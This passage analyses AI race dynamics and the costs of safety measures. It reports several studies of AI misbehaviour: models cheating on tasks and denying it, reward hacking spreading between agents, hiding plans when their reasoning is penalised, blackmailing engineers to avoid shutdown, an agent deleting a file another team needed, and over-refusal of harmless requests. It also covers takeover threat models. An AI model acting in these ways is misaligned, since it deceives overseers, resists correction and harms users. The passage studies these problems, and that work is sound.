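Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had copies of the same language model play this game against each other. They tested seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, most of them small versions built for speed and low cost. Over the first five rounds, the rate of playing Unsafe was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models. For people it was 56%.

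GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but about half of its races fitted none of the eleven common patterns of moves that Pham and colleagues found. Those patterns covered 87% of the cases they compared, and people showed all eleven. GPT-5-nano followed just three patterns in 95% of cases, and nearly all of the Claude models' races fell into two.

The models also responded differently to danger. The table shows how often each played Unsafe under each cap. The figures for people leave out the first round.

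| Player | Cap of 10% | Cap of 60% | Cap of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Some models showed far more risk compensation than people did. For a winner that played like the average Gemini 3 Flash company, reducing the cap from 90% to 60% lowered the chance of a setback from 49% to 43%. The chance would have fallen to 32% if the model's play had not changed, so more reckless play cancelled about two thirds of the safety gain. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time with the 10% cap and almost never with the 90% cap. Making Unsafe moves less dangerous therefore raised its chance of a setback from almost zero to about 10%.

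Pham and colleagues also tested which facts about the race best predicted each player's next move. The rival's last move was the best predictor for people and Claude Sonnet 5. The gap between the companies was the best predictor for GPT-5-nano, and the risk cap was the best for two of the Gemini models. Even with all these facts, predictions of people's moves were only slightly better than guessing.

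#### What the models understood

Pham and colleagues tested understanding of the game most thoroughly in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and correctly calculated expected earnings only 17% of the time. The other models may have done better, but their moves, even when legal, are not enough to show that they understood the risks they were taking.

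Describing a company's executive in the instructions as highly willing to take risks, instead of highly averse to them, raised Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that delegated such decisions to a language model could get cautious or reckless behaviour from the same system, depending on its instructions. These results are weak evidence of how a model would behave when it had real work to do and did not know it was playing a game.

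#### More than two companies

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races between three, four or five companies, but only with the two small OpenAI models.

| Number of companies | Unsafe play by GPT-5-nano | Unsafe play by GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

Neither language model became steadily more reckless as the number of companies grew. Adding companies also changed the payoffs, because they split a fixed benefit each round. If every company plays Safe, each earns 1 unit per round in a race of two, earns nothing in a race of four, and loses 0.2 units in a race of five. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of more rivals from that of lower earnings, so it does not settle the disagreement between the models about how the number of competitors affects danger.

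GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When its instructions described a risk-seeking executive, it played Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues think this reversal is probably because companies take the lead by playing Unsafe more often. The same effect is a problem for the results on people. For GPT-5.4-nano, position made almost no difference.

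The two experiments are not independent tests of the theory. Fernández Domingos and Han also co-wrote *Humans Are More Diverse*, and both papers use the same payoffs, so an unusual feature of the game, such as the loser facing no risk, affects both.

### Strategy exercises

In a strategy exercise, players can negotiate, make threats and change their plans in ways that a choice between two buttons does not allow. In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, players represent states such as the United States and China, and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Ross Gruetzemacher, who works on the game, said in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) that the race is "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States". Players sometimes still prioritized safety when they saw it as part of national security. Seeing it this way makes safety more valuable to them, which could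 help even when it is expensive.

Two sessions of a tabletop exercise from the AI Futures Project show how much the outcome of an AI race can depend on which player is cautious. In one, a cautious and competent US government led an international agreement to pause AI development, and humanity came out ahead easily. In the other, China was the cautious and competent power, most other players acted as people expected their real counterparts to act, and the AI systems won easily. China had much less influence over the other players than the United States did, so a cautious leader may be able to stop a race that an equally cautious follower could not.

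These are single sessions, and the players knew they were in an exercise about AI risk. The people who design and run such games also decide how fast safety research advances and whether it works. Players can find options that a formal model leaves out, but the exercise cannot show how likely those options are to succeed.

### A test of mature safety research

No treatment in either experiment reduces the disadvantage of playing safe. In every round of every two-player race, a Safe move advances a player half a step less and earns 1.4 units less than an Unsafe one. The risk cap changes how dangerous it is to be careless, but not this disadvantage. These experiments therefore don't test the claim that mature safety research helps a careful developer stay ahead.

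A small change to the game could test this. A computer-controlled company would start two steps ahead and always play Safe, while a participant ran the company behind it. The amount of progress lost by playing Safe would differ between groups of participants. The table shows the computer-controlled company's lead if the participant always played Unsafe.

| Steps gained by a Safe move | Lead after five rounds | Lead after nine rounds |
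|---|---|---|
| 1 in every round | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| 1.4 in every round | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 1 at first, rising by 0.1 each round to 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first row, where safety research is immature, the careful company loses its lead by the fifth round. In the second row, companies give up little for safety from the start, and in the third, they give up less as the race goes on. Comparing the second and third rows would show whether people respond only to what they must give up for safety now or also to the prospect of giving up less later. Some participants assigned to the third row could learn the schedule in advance, while others could discover it round by round.

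The payoffs would need to change too. Safe and Unsafe moves should earn the same in each round, so that speed is the only reason to play Unsafe. Both players should also start with money that they lose if the winner has a disaster, because in the current game a disaster doesn't reduce the loser's payoff. A separate treatment could measure risk compensation by making Unsafe moves less dangerous without changing what players give up by playing Safe.

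The experiment would need more participants than the existing one, about 136 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the difference between the 10% and 60% caps. A second version, with people in both roles and the head start assigned at random, could then show whether leaders use safety measures that require little sacrifice or cut them anyway, and whether being behind makes people reckless.

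If the claim is right, participants should play Unsafe less often when Safe moves carry little penalty, because they can no longer catch the leader by cutting safety. The group whose penalty falls gradually might play Unsafe more often at first, because followers who know that safety will soon carry no penalty for the leader have only a few rounds left to catch up by playing Unsafe.

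## What safety costs in current AI systems and who gains from cheaper methods

In the laboratory races, the experimenters chose how much a Safe move would slow players down. For real AI systems, developers and academics have measured the extra computing power, wrongful refusals and lost accuracy that some safeguards cause. Anthropic's figures for one safeguard show how quickly such a drawback can shrink.

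### Screening conversations for weapons requests

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are AI models that monitor conversations with its model Claude and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are meant to stop "universal jailbreaks", tricks that get past a model's safeguards on most questions about such weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

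*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that uses much less compute. The old system judged requests and answers separately, so attackers could split a request into innocent-looking pieces or have the model answer in code words. Anthropic's researchers first tried a classifier that reads each answer together with the request. It was harder to fool but used 50% more compute. They then added a lighter first stage that passes only suspicious conversations to that classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a "probe", a simple formula applied to numbers Claude already computes while writing its answer. The probe needs almost no extra compute and passes on about 5.5% of conversations.

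| System | Computing cost relative to the old system | Serious jailbreaks found per million test queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Answer read together with request | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 28% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Assuming the old system still added 23.7% to computing costs, the new one adds about 0.8%. Part of this saving had little to do with safety research. An updated second-stage classifier, run more efficiently, cut the cost to a third on its own.

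The improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new rate of 0.05% with 0.38% from 2025, but in their measurements the old system's rate was only 0.073%. They had adjusted the old system to refuse about 0.1% of a public set of conversations, which may explain most of the difference. Some of the refused requests were probably dangerous, so these rates also overstate wrongful refusals.

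The new system may not be much harder to break than the old one either. Testers found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old system. At the old rate, they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding no more than one.

### What safety training costs reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, tested the effects of training such a model to refuse harmful requests. They took a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and trained one copy on 1,000 short, fixed refusals and another on 1,000 examples with long reasoning. The table shows average accuracy on three maths and science tests, and how often each model gave a harmful answer to a harmful question.

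| Model | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 41% | 17% |
| After reasoning training | 63% | 60% |
| After further training on short refusals | 32% | 1% |
| After further training on examples with long reasoning | 56% | 31% |

Training on the short refusals made the model much safer but removed more accuracy than the reasoning training had added. The safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so its drawback was almost entirely the lost performance. Training another reasoning model, LIMO32B, on the examples with long reasoning lowered its accuracy on a science test from 49% to 41% without making it any safer.

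Researchers have since found ways to reduce the loss. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that the damage came from training a model on text unlike its own, so they had a 7-billion-parameter model reword the safety examples before training on them. Training on the original short refusals cut the model's accuracy from 58% to 19% and raised its share of safe responses from 38% to over 99%. With the reworded examples, accuracy fell only to 49% and the share of safe responses rose to 96%.

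Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained models on safety and reasoning at the same time. Training changes a model in small steps. If a step that improves safety would make reasoning worse, their method removes the harmful part of the step:

corrected step = s − (s · r / |r|²) × r, whenever s · r is negative

Here s is the step that would improve safety, r is the step that would improve reasoning, and s · r is negative when the two conflict. For example, if s is (3, −1) and r is (0, 2), the corrected step is (3, 0), which keeps all the progress in the first direction and removes the backward movement in the second.

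With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on general tests fell only slightly, from 65.5 to 64.8, while its average safety score rose from 44 to 93. But it also refused 48% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, up from 5% before the training. A version that Sun and colleagues also trained to answer such requests still refused 22%. Much of the loss in usefulness had shifted from wrong answers to unhelpful refusals. Ordinary users would see fewer of these refusals, because the test contains only requests that look dangerous.

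These results don't give a single figure for how much safety training lowers a model's performance. Training on STAR-1, a public set of safety examples, lowered one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 17 points in Xie and colleagues' tests, and another's by only 4 points in Sun and colleagues' tests. The two groups also used different tests of accuracy.

It can be hard to tell whether a cheap method has worked. After training on a third set of examples, Xie and colleagues' model responded safely 98% of the time on three safety tests but gave harmful answers to 40% of the questions on a fourth. A developer that ran only the first three tests would have thought its model was almost completely safe.

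### Readable reasoning and safety that sells

A model's written reasoning is another safeguard, because people or other models can read it and notice a plan to cheat. OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising a model for writing down such plans can teach it to hide them and keep cheating. Developers who want to keep the reasoning readable therefore have to give up a direct way of training it. OpenAI also reported that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but needs more computing power. OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax".

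Some safety methods have a negative tax, because they make a system more useful. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained on human feedback to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times larger. But *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes evidence that feedback training also weakens skills such as translation and reading comprehension, and that a small loss remains after the known remedies are applied. Whether the tax is positive or negative depends on what the developer measures. Developers in a commercial race probably care more about customers' preferences than about a small loss in translation skill.

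A safety measure can also appear to reduce a model's ability when it has not. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average, they passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating (looking up a published solution, for example). Stopping a model from cheating could therefore lower its score on such a test by up to 15 percentage points without changing its real ability. If customers choose models by their test scores, the developer could lose sales.

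### How well the methods carry over to new situations

A cheap safety method is of limited use to a careful developer if it works only in the situations the developer trained for. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that carries over to new situations. Anthropic had earlier found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to give good advice to users facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour in the fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, even though the user, not the model, faced the dilemma in the training examples.

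According to a summary of Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, training on 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice worked as well as training on 84 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the test. The scenarios improved the models' scores on the test but not in separate audits. The researchers also trained models on stories about AIs that behave well and documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. This cut misbehaviour to less than a third of its previous level.

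Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, gave a less encouraging assessment in December 2026. Jack Lindsey wrote for the team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible, because some training carries over well but developers can't yet rely on this. A careful developer therefore has to test its system in each new kind of situation.

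Teamwork is one such situation. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). Among agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. On new problems, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work. A developer that tested its agents only one at a time could badly underestimate how often they would cheat in a team.

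Telling a model not to cheat is the cheapest safeguard. In Kouremetis's tests, the strictest instructions lowered the rate of cheating from 33% to 8.5%. But eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the instructions made four models cheat more often. Developers also can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it.

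### How evenly safety practice has spread

The security company Gray Swan has found very large differences in how often different developers' models cheat. If every developer used the best available methods, one might expect the rates to be about equal. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table also includes figures from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

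| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | – | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The models that cheat least are also among the most capable, so their developers have not had to give up a leading position to reduce cheating. Customers don't want agents that fake their work, which gives every developer a commercial reason to prevent cheating. Even so, developers have not applied the best practice to every model.

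Cheating rates may differ for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, although its teams can presumably share methods. Gemini 3.8 Flash is an older-generation model from Google's cheaper line, so Google may have known better methods by the time of the test but not applied them to this model. Anthropic's models also differ by generation, with Claude Opus 5.5 cheating in 4.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5 in 14.1%.

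Developers may also have different priorities. Google's newest models were among the strongest on Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. How models interpret the instructions could also matter, given how much the wording changed the results in Kouremetis's study. The order of the best models is uncertain because the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance.

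Safeguards against misuse seem to differ less, at least between two of these models. Gemini 4 Neon did ten times worse than GPT-6.2 Astra on cheating, but two to four times worse on tests of these safeguards. Single attempts to break the safeguards against helping with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time for Neon and 1.4% for Astra. For biological weapons, the figures were 6.2% and 2.9%.

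### Who gains when a developer publishes a method

AI companies publish many of their safety methods. In work done partly at Anthropic, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a step before the usual alignment training, in which models trained on documents about how they should behave. This substantially reduced misbehaviour in fictional dilemmas, and any rival can use the published paper and code. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also screens conversations in two stages, the first of which looks for dangerous topics. A rival that adopts a published method must still pay to fit it to its own models and test it. Anthropic's testers, for instance, spent over 1,700 hours trying to break the latest classifiers.

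The Armstrong model can show how sharing affects a leader. So far, both developers have paid the same price for safety. If their prices differ, the follower stops contesting the race as long as the leader's safety is no higher than

lead / (leader's price − (1 − e) × follower's price)

where e is the follower's enmity, and safety cannot go above 1. With equal prices, this is the earlier formula. The table gives results for a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.6, when a new method halves the price of safety from 1 to 0.5.

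| Who has the new method | Most safety the leader can afford | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.17 | 83% |
| Only the follower | 0.13 | 88% |
| Both | 0.33 | 67% |
| Only the leader | 1 | 0% |

Sharing the method makes this race safer than it was before the discovery, but much less safe than if the leader had kept the method to itself. A follower that also has the method can overtake the leader and still be fairly safe, which makes overtaking more attractive. Without the method, the follower would have to drop most of its precautions to win.

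This argument for secrecy is strong only if the race ends when the leader finishes and nobody else can cause a disaster. But several companies release powerful systems within months of one another, and each could cause serious harm. A leader that withheld a good method would be exposed to the dangers of its rivals' systems. Publishing the method reduces the leader's protection but makes those systems safer.

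How much safer a published method makes rival developers depends on the tax that remains. If the tax is negative, rivals have a commercial reason to copy the method, however little they care about safety. If it is positive, publication mainly helps developers that were already willing to accept some tax for safety. Others will ignore the method unless customers, regulators or their own staff demand it.

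### How a developer's strength affects its safety budget

Redwood Research works on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy. Its *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer as having a "safety budget", the amount of usefulness it will give up for safety. Redwood argues that this budget can grow as the developer becomes more capable.

A developer that wants to be careful may feel rushed, perhaps because a rival is a year behind. If each further gain in speed is worth less to it than the last, it loses less by slowing down when it is already fast. Suppose the value of progress is the square root of the amount made each month, and a safety measure reduces progress by 2 units a month. A developer that makes 10 units a month loses 0.33 in value by adopting the measure, while one that makes 20 loses only 0.23. If both value the added safety at 0.3,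 only the faster developer adopts it.

The result can reverse if safety reduces progress by a fixed percentage. With a measure that slows development by 20%, the slower developer loses 0.33 and the faster one loses 0.47. If the added safety is worth 0.4 to each, only the slower developer now adopts the measure. Many real safety burdens are proportional in this way, including the classifiers' use of computing power. The safety budget then grows only if the value of extra speed falls more steeply. A secure lead could have that effect, because a developer that is almost certain to stay ahead gains little by going faster.

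Redwood adds that new capabilities often spread to rivals through products, staff who change jobs, conversations and hacking. A leading developer may therefore become more capable but extend its lead only briefly, which leaves it as rushed as before.

The model also assumes that a developer chooses the measures that reduce risk most for their cost. Redwood doubts that developers will always do this. A company under pressure from regulators, the public or poorly informed employees may choose whatever satisfies them. It might adopt an expensive measure that outsiders can easily check and ignore a cheaper one that works better. More mature safety research would then do less to help a careful developer keep its lead, because the developer would still be paying for the wrong measures.

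### The cost for more capable systems

Anthropic's latest classifiers come to about 0.8% of computing costs, less than the 1–10% that even the optimists in Dafoe's agenda expected safety to cost. But that estimate was for reliably preventing catastrophe, and the classifiers address only one route to it, in which a person uses AI to help make a weapon. They are not designed to stop an AI system that pursues harmful aims of its own.

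Researchers can also infer little from measurements on current models about how safety training's effect on performance changes as systems improve. Sun and colleagues applied their method to models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. Average scores on general tests rose by 1.5 points for the smallest model, fell by 0.7 for the next and rose by 0.5 for the third. The largest model lost 1.3 points on a test of knowledge. These changes show no clear trend with size, and the gains may not come from safety training, because the models also practised maths and coding problems.

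These models were learning to refuse requests that people already recognise as harmful, which doesn't necessarily get harder as models grow. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples could teach a model to refuse effectively. They concluded that safety training may mainly activate knowledge that the model already has. Developers of a much more capable system may need it to act safely when they can't tell which action is safe. They would then have no correct examples to train it on, and nobody has measured how long it would take to find another method.

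## How much safety a lead could buy

A developer that is ahead can slow down and use its lead to find the safety methods it lacks. How much safer this makes its systems depends on how long the lead lasts and how much research can be done in that time. Researchers in 2026 measured leads of months, while some forecasters think the research needs years. Whether a lead is long enough therefore depends heavily on whether AI systems can speed up the research.

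### Keeping capability within a safety range

In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described the task with a simple model. Each developer has a "capability frontier", the most powerful system it has built so far, and a "safety range", which reaches up to the most powerful system it could build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. The model works with any standard of safety, whether it allows a 1% or a 0.01% chance of losing control of the system.

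Progress on safety extends the range of AI capabilities a developer can handle safely. The developer also has to be able to tell where that range ends, which Carlsmith calls risk evaluation, and to stop there, which he calls capability restraint. He compares the developer to explorers in a dark cave with patches of slime that release poison gas when touched. The explorers need a heat lamp to melt the slime and a torch to see it, but neither helps unless they can wait for the lamp to clear the way.

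The safety range resembles the threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model, except that each developer has its own range. A careful leader may know methods that its rivals don't, so a system can be inside the leader's range but outside theirs. If the leader publishes those methods, its rivals' ranges grow.

In a later essay, Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes two ways for a developer to slow down alone. It can "burn a lead", which means slowing down only for as long as it stays ahead. Or it can drop out of the race, perhaps to do safety research that everyone can use, and let others overtake it. If every developer races to build a lead that it can burn later, their leads may all be small.

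### How a small lead could grow

A lead of a few months would be worth more to a cautious developer that had trustworthy AI systems able to do research about as well as people. It could run many copies of them at once to work on aligning the next generation, look for convincing evidence of danger and protect its models from theft. Cheaper alignment methods would make it easier for other developers to be careful, and evidence of danger would give them a reason to be. Careful developers might then keep widening a small lead until they ran most of the world's advanced AI, and could work with governments to set standards for the rest.

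This requires the first such systems to be fairly easy to align. Otherwise the leader has many capable AI researchers that it can't trust. Followers will also have similar systems within months and can use them to catch up, so the leader has to achieve something before its head start disappears.

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five plans, each of which needs less political will than the one before and leaves less time for safety work.

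| Plan | Who makes time for safety | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, under a strong international agreement | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years |
| C | A leading company that spends its own lead | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power | Little |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These numbers are his judgement, and the difference between them reflects Plan A's much greater investment in safety and slower, more controlled advance in capability, as well as the ten years. He still thought people should mainly work on Plans C and D, which depend on AI companies' leaders and staff.

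#### When to spend the lead

The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a rough draft of how a company could carry out Plan C if its rivals would overtake it within 1 to 12 months. The company waits before pausing because its AI systems speed up safety research more as they improve, so a later month of pause yields more research. If AI makes this research three times as fast now and ten times as fast next year, a four-month pause yields 12 months' worth of research now and 40 months' worth next year.

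By default, the company pauses when its AI systems are capable enough to take over all its AI research, including the safety research. It then spends most of its lead making them trustworthy before handing the work over to them. It keeps some of the lead because the systems will also need time to develop their successors carefully.

Waiting this long is riskier if the company can't reliably contain systems it doesn't yet trust. In that case it could pause sooner, but according to the draft, it is probably safer overall to accept some risk of losing control early on, because this leaves more time to make the handover safe. The case for an early pause is stronger if the company has an unusually long lead, or if its followers depend on stolen models and methods. If they do, a pause slows them too, and the leader loses almost nothing.

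Afterwards, the company can spread its methods to its rivals if the safety tax is low. If the tax is high, rivals that are racing hard will refuse the methods, and the leader may lose its position by using them itself. It would then have to outrun its rivals despite the tax, or stop them through regulation or sabotage. A leader that uses its lead well is therefore still in danger if it ends up with methods that work but carry a high safety tax. The draft describes a takeover by misaligned AI as "arguably the most likely outcome" of Plan C.

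The same reasoning could lead a cautious developer to race for years before it prioritises safety. Under such a plan, it lets safety work slow it by no more than about 5% until AI has roughly tripled the speed of software research. During this period it uses its safety budget mostly to prepare, by publicising evidence of danger, learning how to get reliable safety research out of AI systems and improving its security. Later it aims to hand its research over to trustworthy AI or agree a long pause with its rivals. If neither is possible, it may stop and let them overtake it.

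The case for going fast early is that the first systems pose little extreme risk, while a developer near the front gets more money, computing power and influence. But until it slows down, this developer behaves almost exactly like one that never intends to. Its speed pressures its rivals, and it can always argue that it must stay ahead a little longer to do good later. Outsiders would have more reason to believe the plan if they could check for themselves when the agreed point for slowing down had arrived.

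### How long the leads are

Researchers usually measure a lead by how long ago the leader had a model as capable as the follower's best one. The research group Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many capability tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests, and published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* in July 2026. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese model with open weights, so anyone can download and run it.

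| Measured by | Follower | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all abilities | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | About 4 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 on average |

The first four rows compare Chinese models with American ones, and the last compares open-weight models with the best closed ones. The average Chinese lag of seven months is within Greenblatt's range for Plan C. Only the longest gaps would reach Plan B's one to three years.

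The measured size of a lead depends on the test. Developers can train for public tests, which makes followers look closer to the leader than they are. GLM-5.2 scored 91% on a public set of difficult science questions, close to the 96% of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a software test that CAISI wrote and kept private, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, had placed the model's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on the private test it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

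In July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had beaten the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in tests of building the visible parts of websites. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was well behind the best American models in cyberattacks. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It also developed none of 41 attacks to the point of running its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for about 20. The lead in cyberattacks matters more than web design to a leader that wants time to make dangerous abilities safe.

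It is unclear whether the leads are growing. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the UK's AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten in early 2025. But in late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. The reasons included American export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the answers of a better one).

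#### Rivals in the same country

An American company's closest rival is usually another American company. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's best model was almost six months behind the general trend at one point in September 2024 and nearly two months ahead of it that December. Google DeepMind's best model has ranged from slightly ahead of the trend to about seven months behind it. Companies improve in jumps, so one that seems far behind may be a few weeks from its next release. Unreleased systems may also change the order.

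A single American company therefore can't use the whole seven-month lead over China, because if it paused for that long, other American companies would probably pass it before Chinese companies did. American companies could use the whole lead only if they all slowed down together, under an agreement or a law. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic even about domestic regulation, but he is more optimistic about it than about restraint between countries, because national governments can already set and enforce rules.

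A past lag may also differ from the time a follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped. A follower moving at the leader's former pace would take about as long as the lag. One that learned mainly from the leader's products would take longer, since it would soon have nothing new to copy.

### How much time safety may need

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the right choices could make the risks of AI "very small". He wants developers to slow down but opposes stopping. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project that very small risks would require many years of slowdown. The group thinks researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. Since the American lead over China is far shorter than the time needed,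 Lifland concluded that the two countries would probably have to slow down together.

They disagree about how much research is left, and no measurement can settle that yet. But the difference between months and years matters less if AI can do most of the work. If the remaining research would take W months at today's pace, and AI makes everything except a share f of it k times as fast, it takes

time needed = W × (f + (1 − f)/k).

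The share f might include experiments that take a fixed time to run, or decisions that people have to make and check themselves. The table shows how many months five years of research would take.

| Share of work that AI can't speed up | AI makes the rest 5 times as fast | 20 times as fast | 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 16.8 | 8.7 | 6.5 |
| 25% | 24 | 17.3 | 15.5 |

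With a seven-month lead, no speed-up is large enough to finish the research in time if more than about 12% of the work has to be done without AI's help. The maturity of safety research at the start of the pause therefore matters a great deal, because work done beforehand doesn't have to fit into the pause. If only one year of research remained, a leader could finish it in less than five months with a fivefold speed-up, even if a quarter of the work still had to proceed at today's pace.

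#### How much time a slowdown provides

Pausing only part of a developer's work can also do little to delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland's group modelled a company delaying a pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training a model) by six weeks while continuing its other research. They estimated that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two or three days later, although Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the delay.

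Waiting before using a new model for AI research slows AI progress more, because those models speed up the development of their successors. Amodei has proposed a minimum wait of 60 to 90 days. If companies applied it to every improvement from January 2027, the forecasting model predicts that AI would fully automate AI research about two months later than otherwise, and nearly all office work three and a half to five months later. With a 14-day wait, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks. These delays are the middle values of very wide ranges.

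#### If two countries slow down together

If two countries both prefer restraint, an agreement between them could provide more time than any lead. Carlsmith gives an example in which one country has a 50% chance of causing human extinction if it rushes to build superintelligent AI, and its rival has a 60% chance if it rushes instead. If both go slowly, the risk is 10%, and the resulting world is somewhere between what each would have wanted.

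Suppose a country has the payoffs of the Armstrong model and values the shared outcome halfway between the two victories. Rushing alone is worth 0.5, and going slowly together is worth 0.9 × (1 − e/2), where e is the country's enmity. The country therefore prefers going slowly together to rushing alone unless its enmity is above about 0.89, but if it expects its rival to rush, it does better to rush too. Mutual restraint and mutual racing can both last, as in RAND's model of two countries. Carlsmith warns that a country that doesn't believe in the danger will rush whatever the other side does.

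### Whether AI can do the safety research

Recent results suggest that AI can be very good at speeding up some safety research but may be poor at the rest. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026), AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic reduced ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. Their best methods worked better than the ideas of 28 experienced researchers.

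The agents could measure all ten failures, so they could try a method, check the score and try again as often as their computing power allowed. Much of the remaining work has no such score, because nobody knows how to measure whether a system more capable than its developers is trustworthy.

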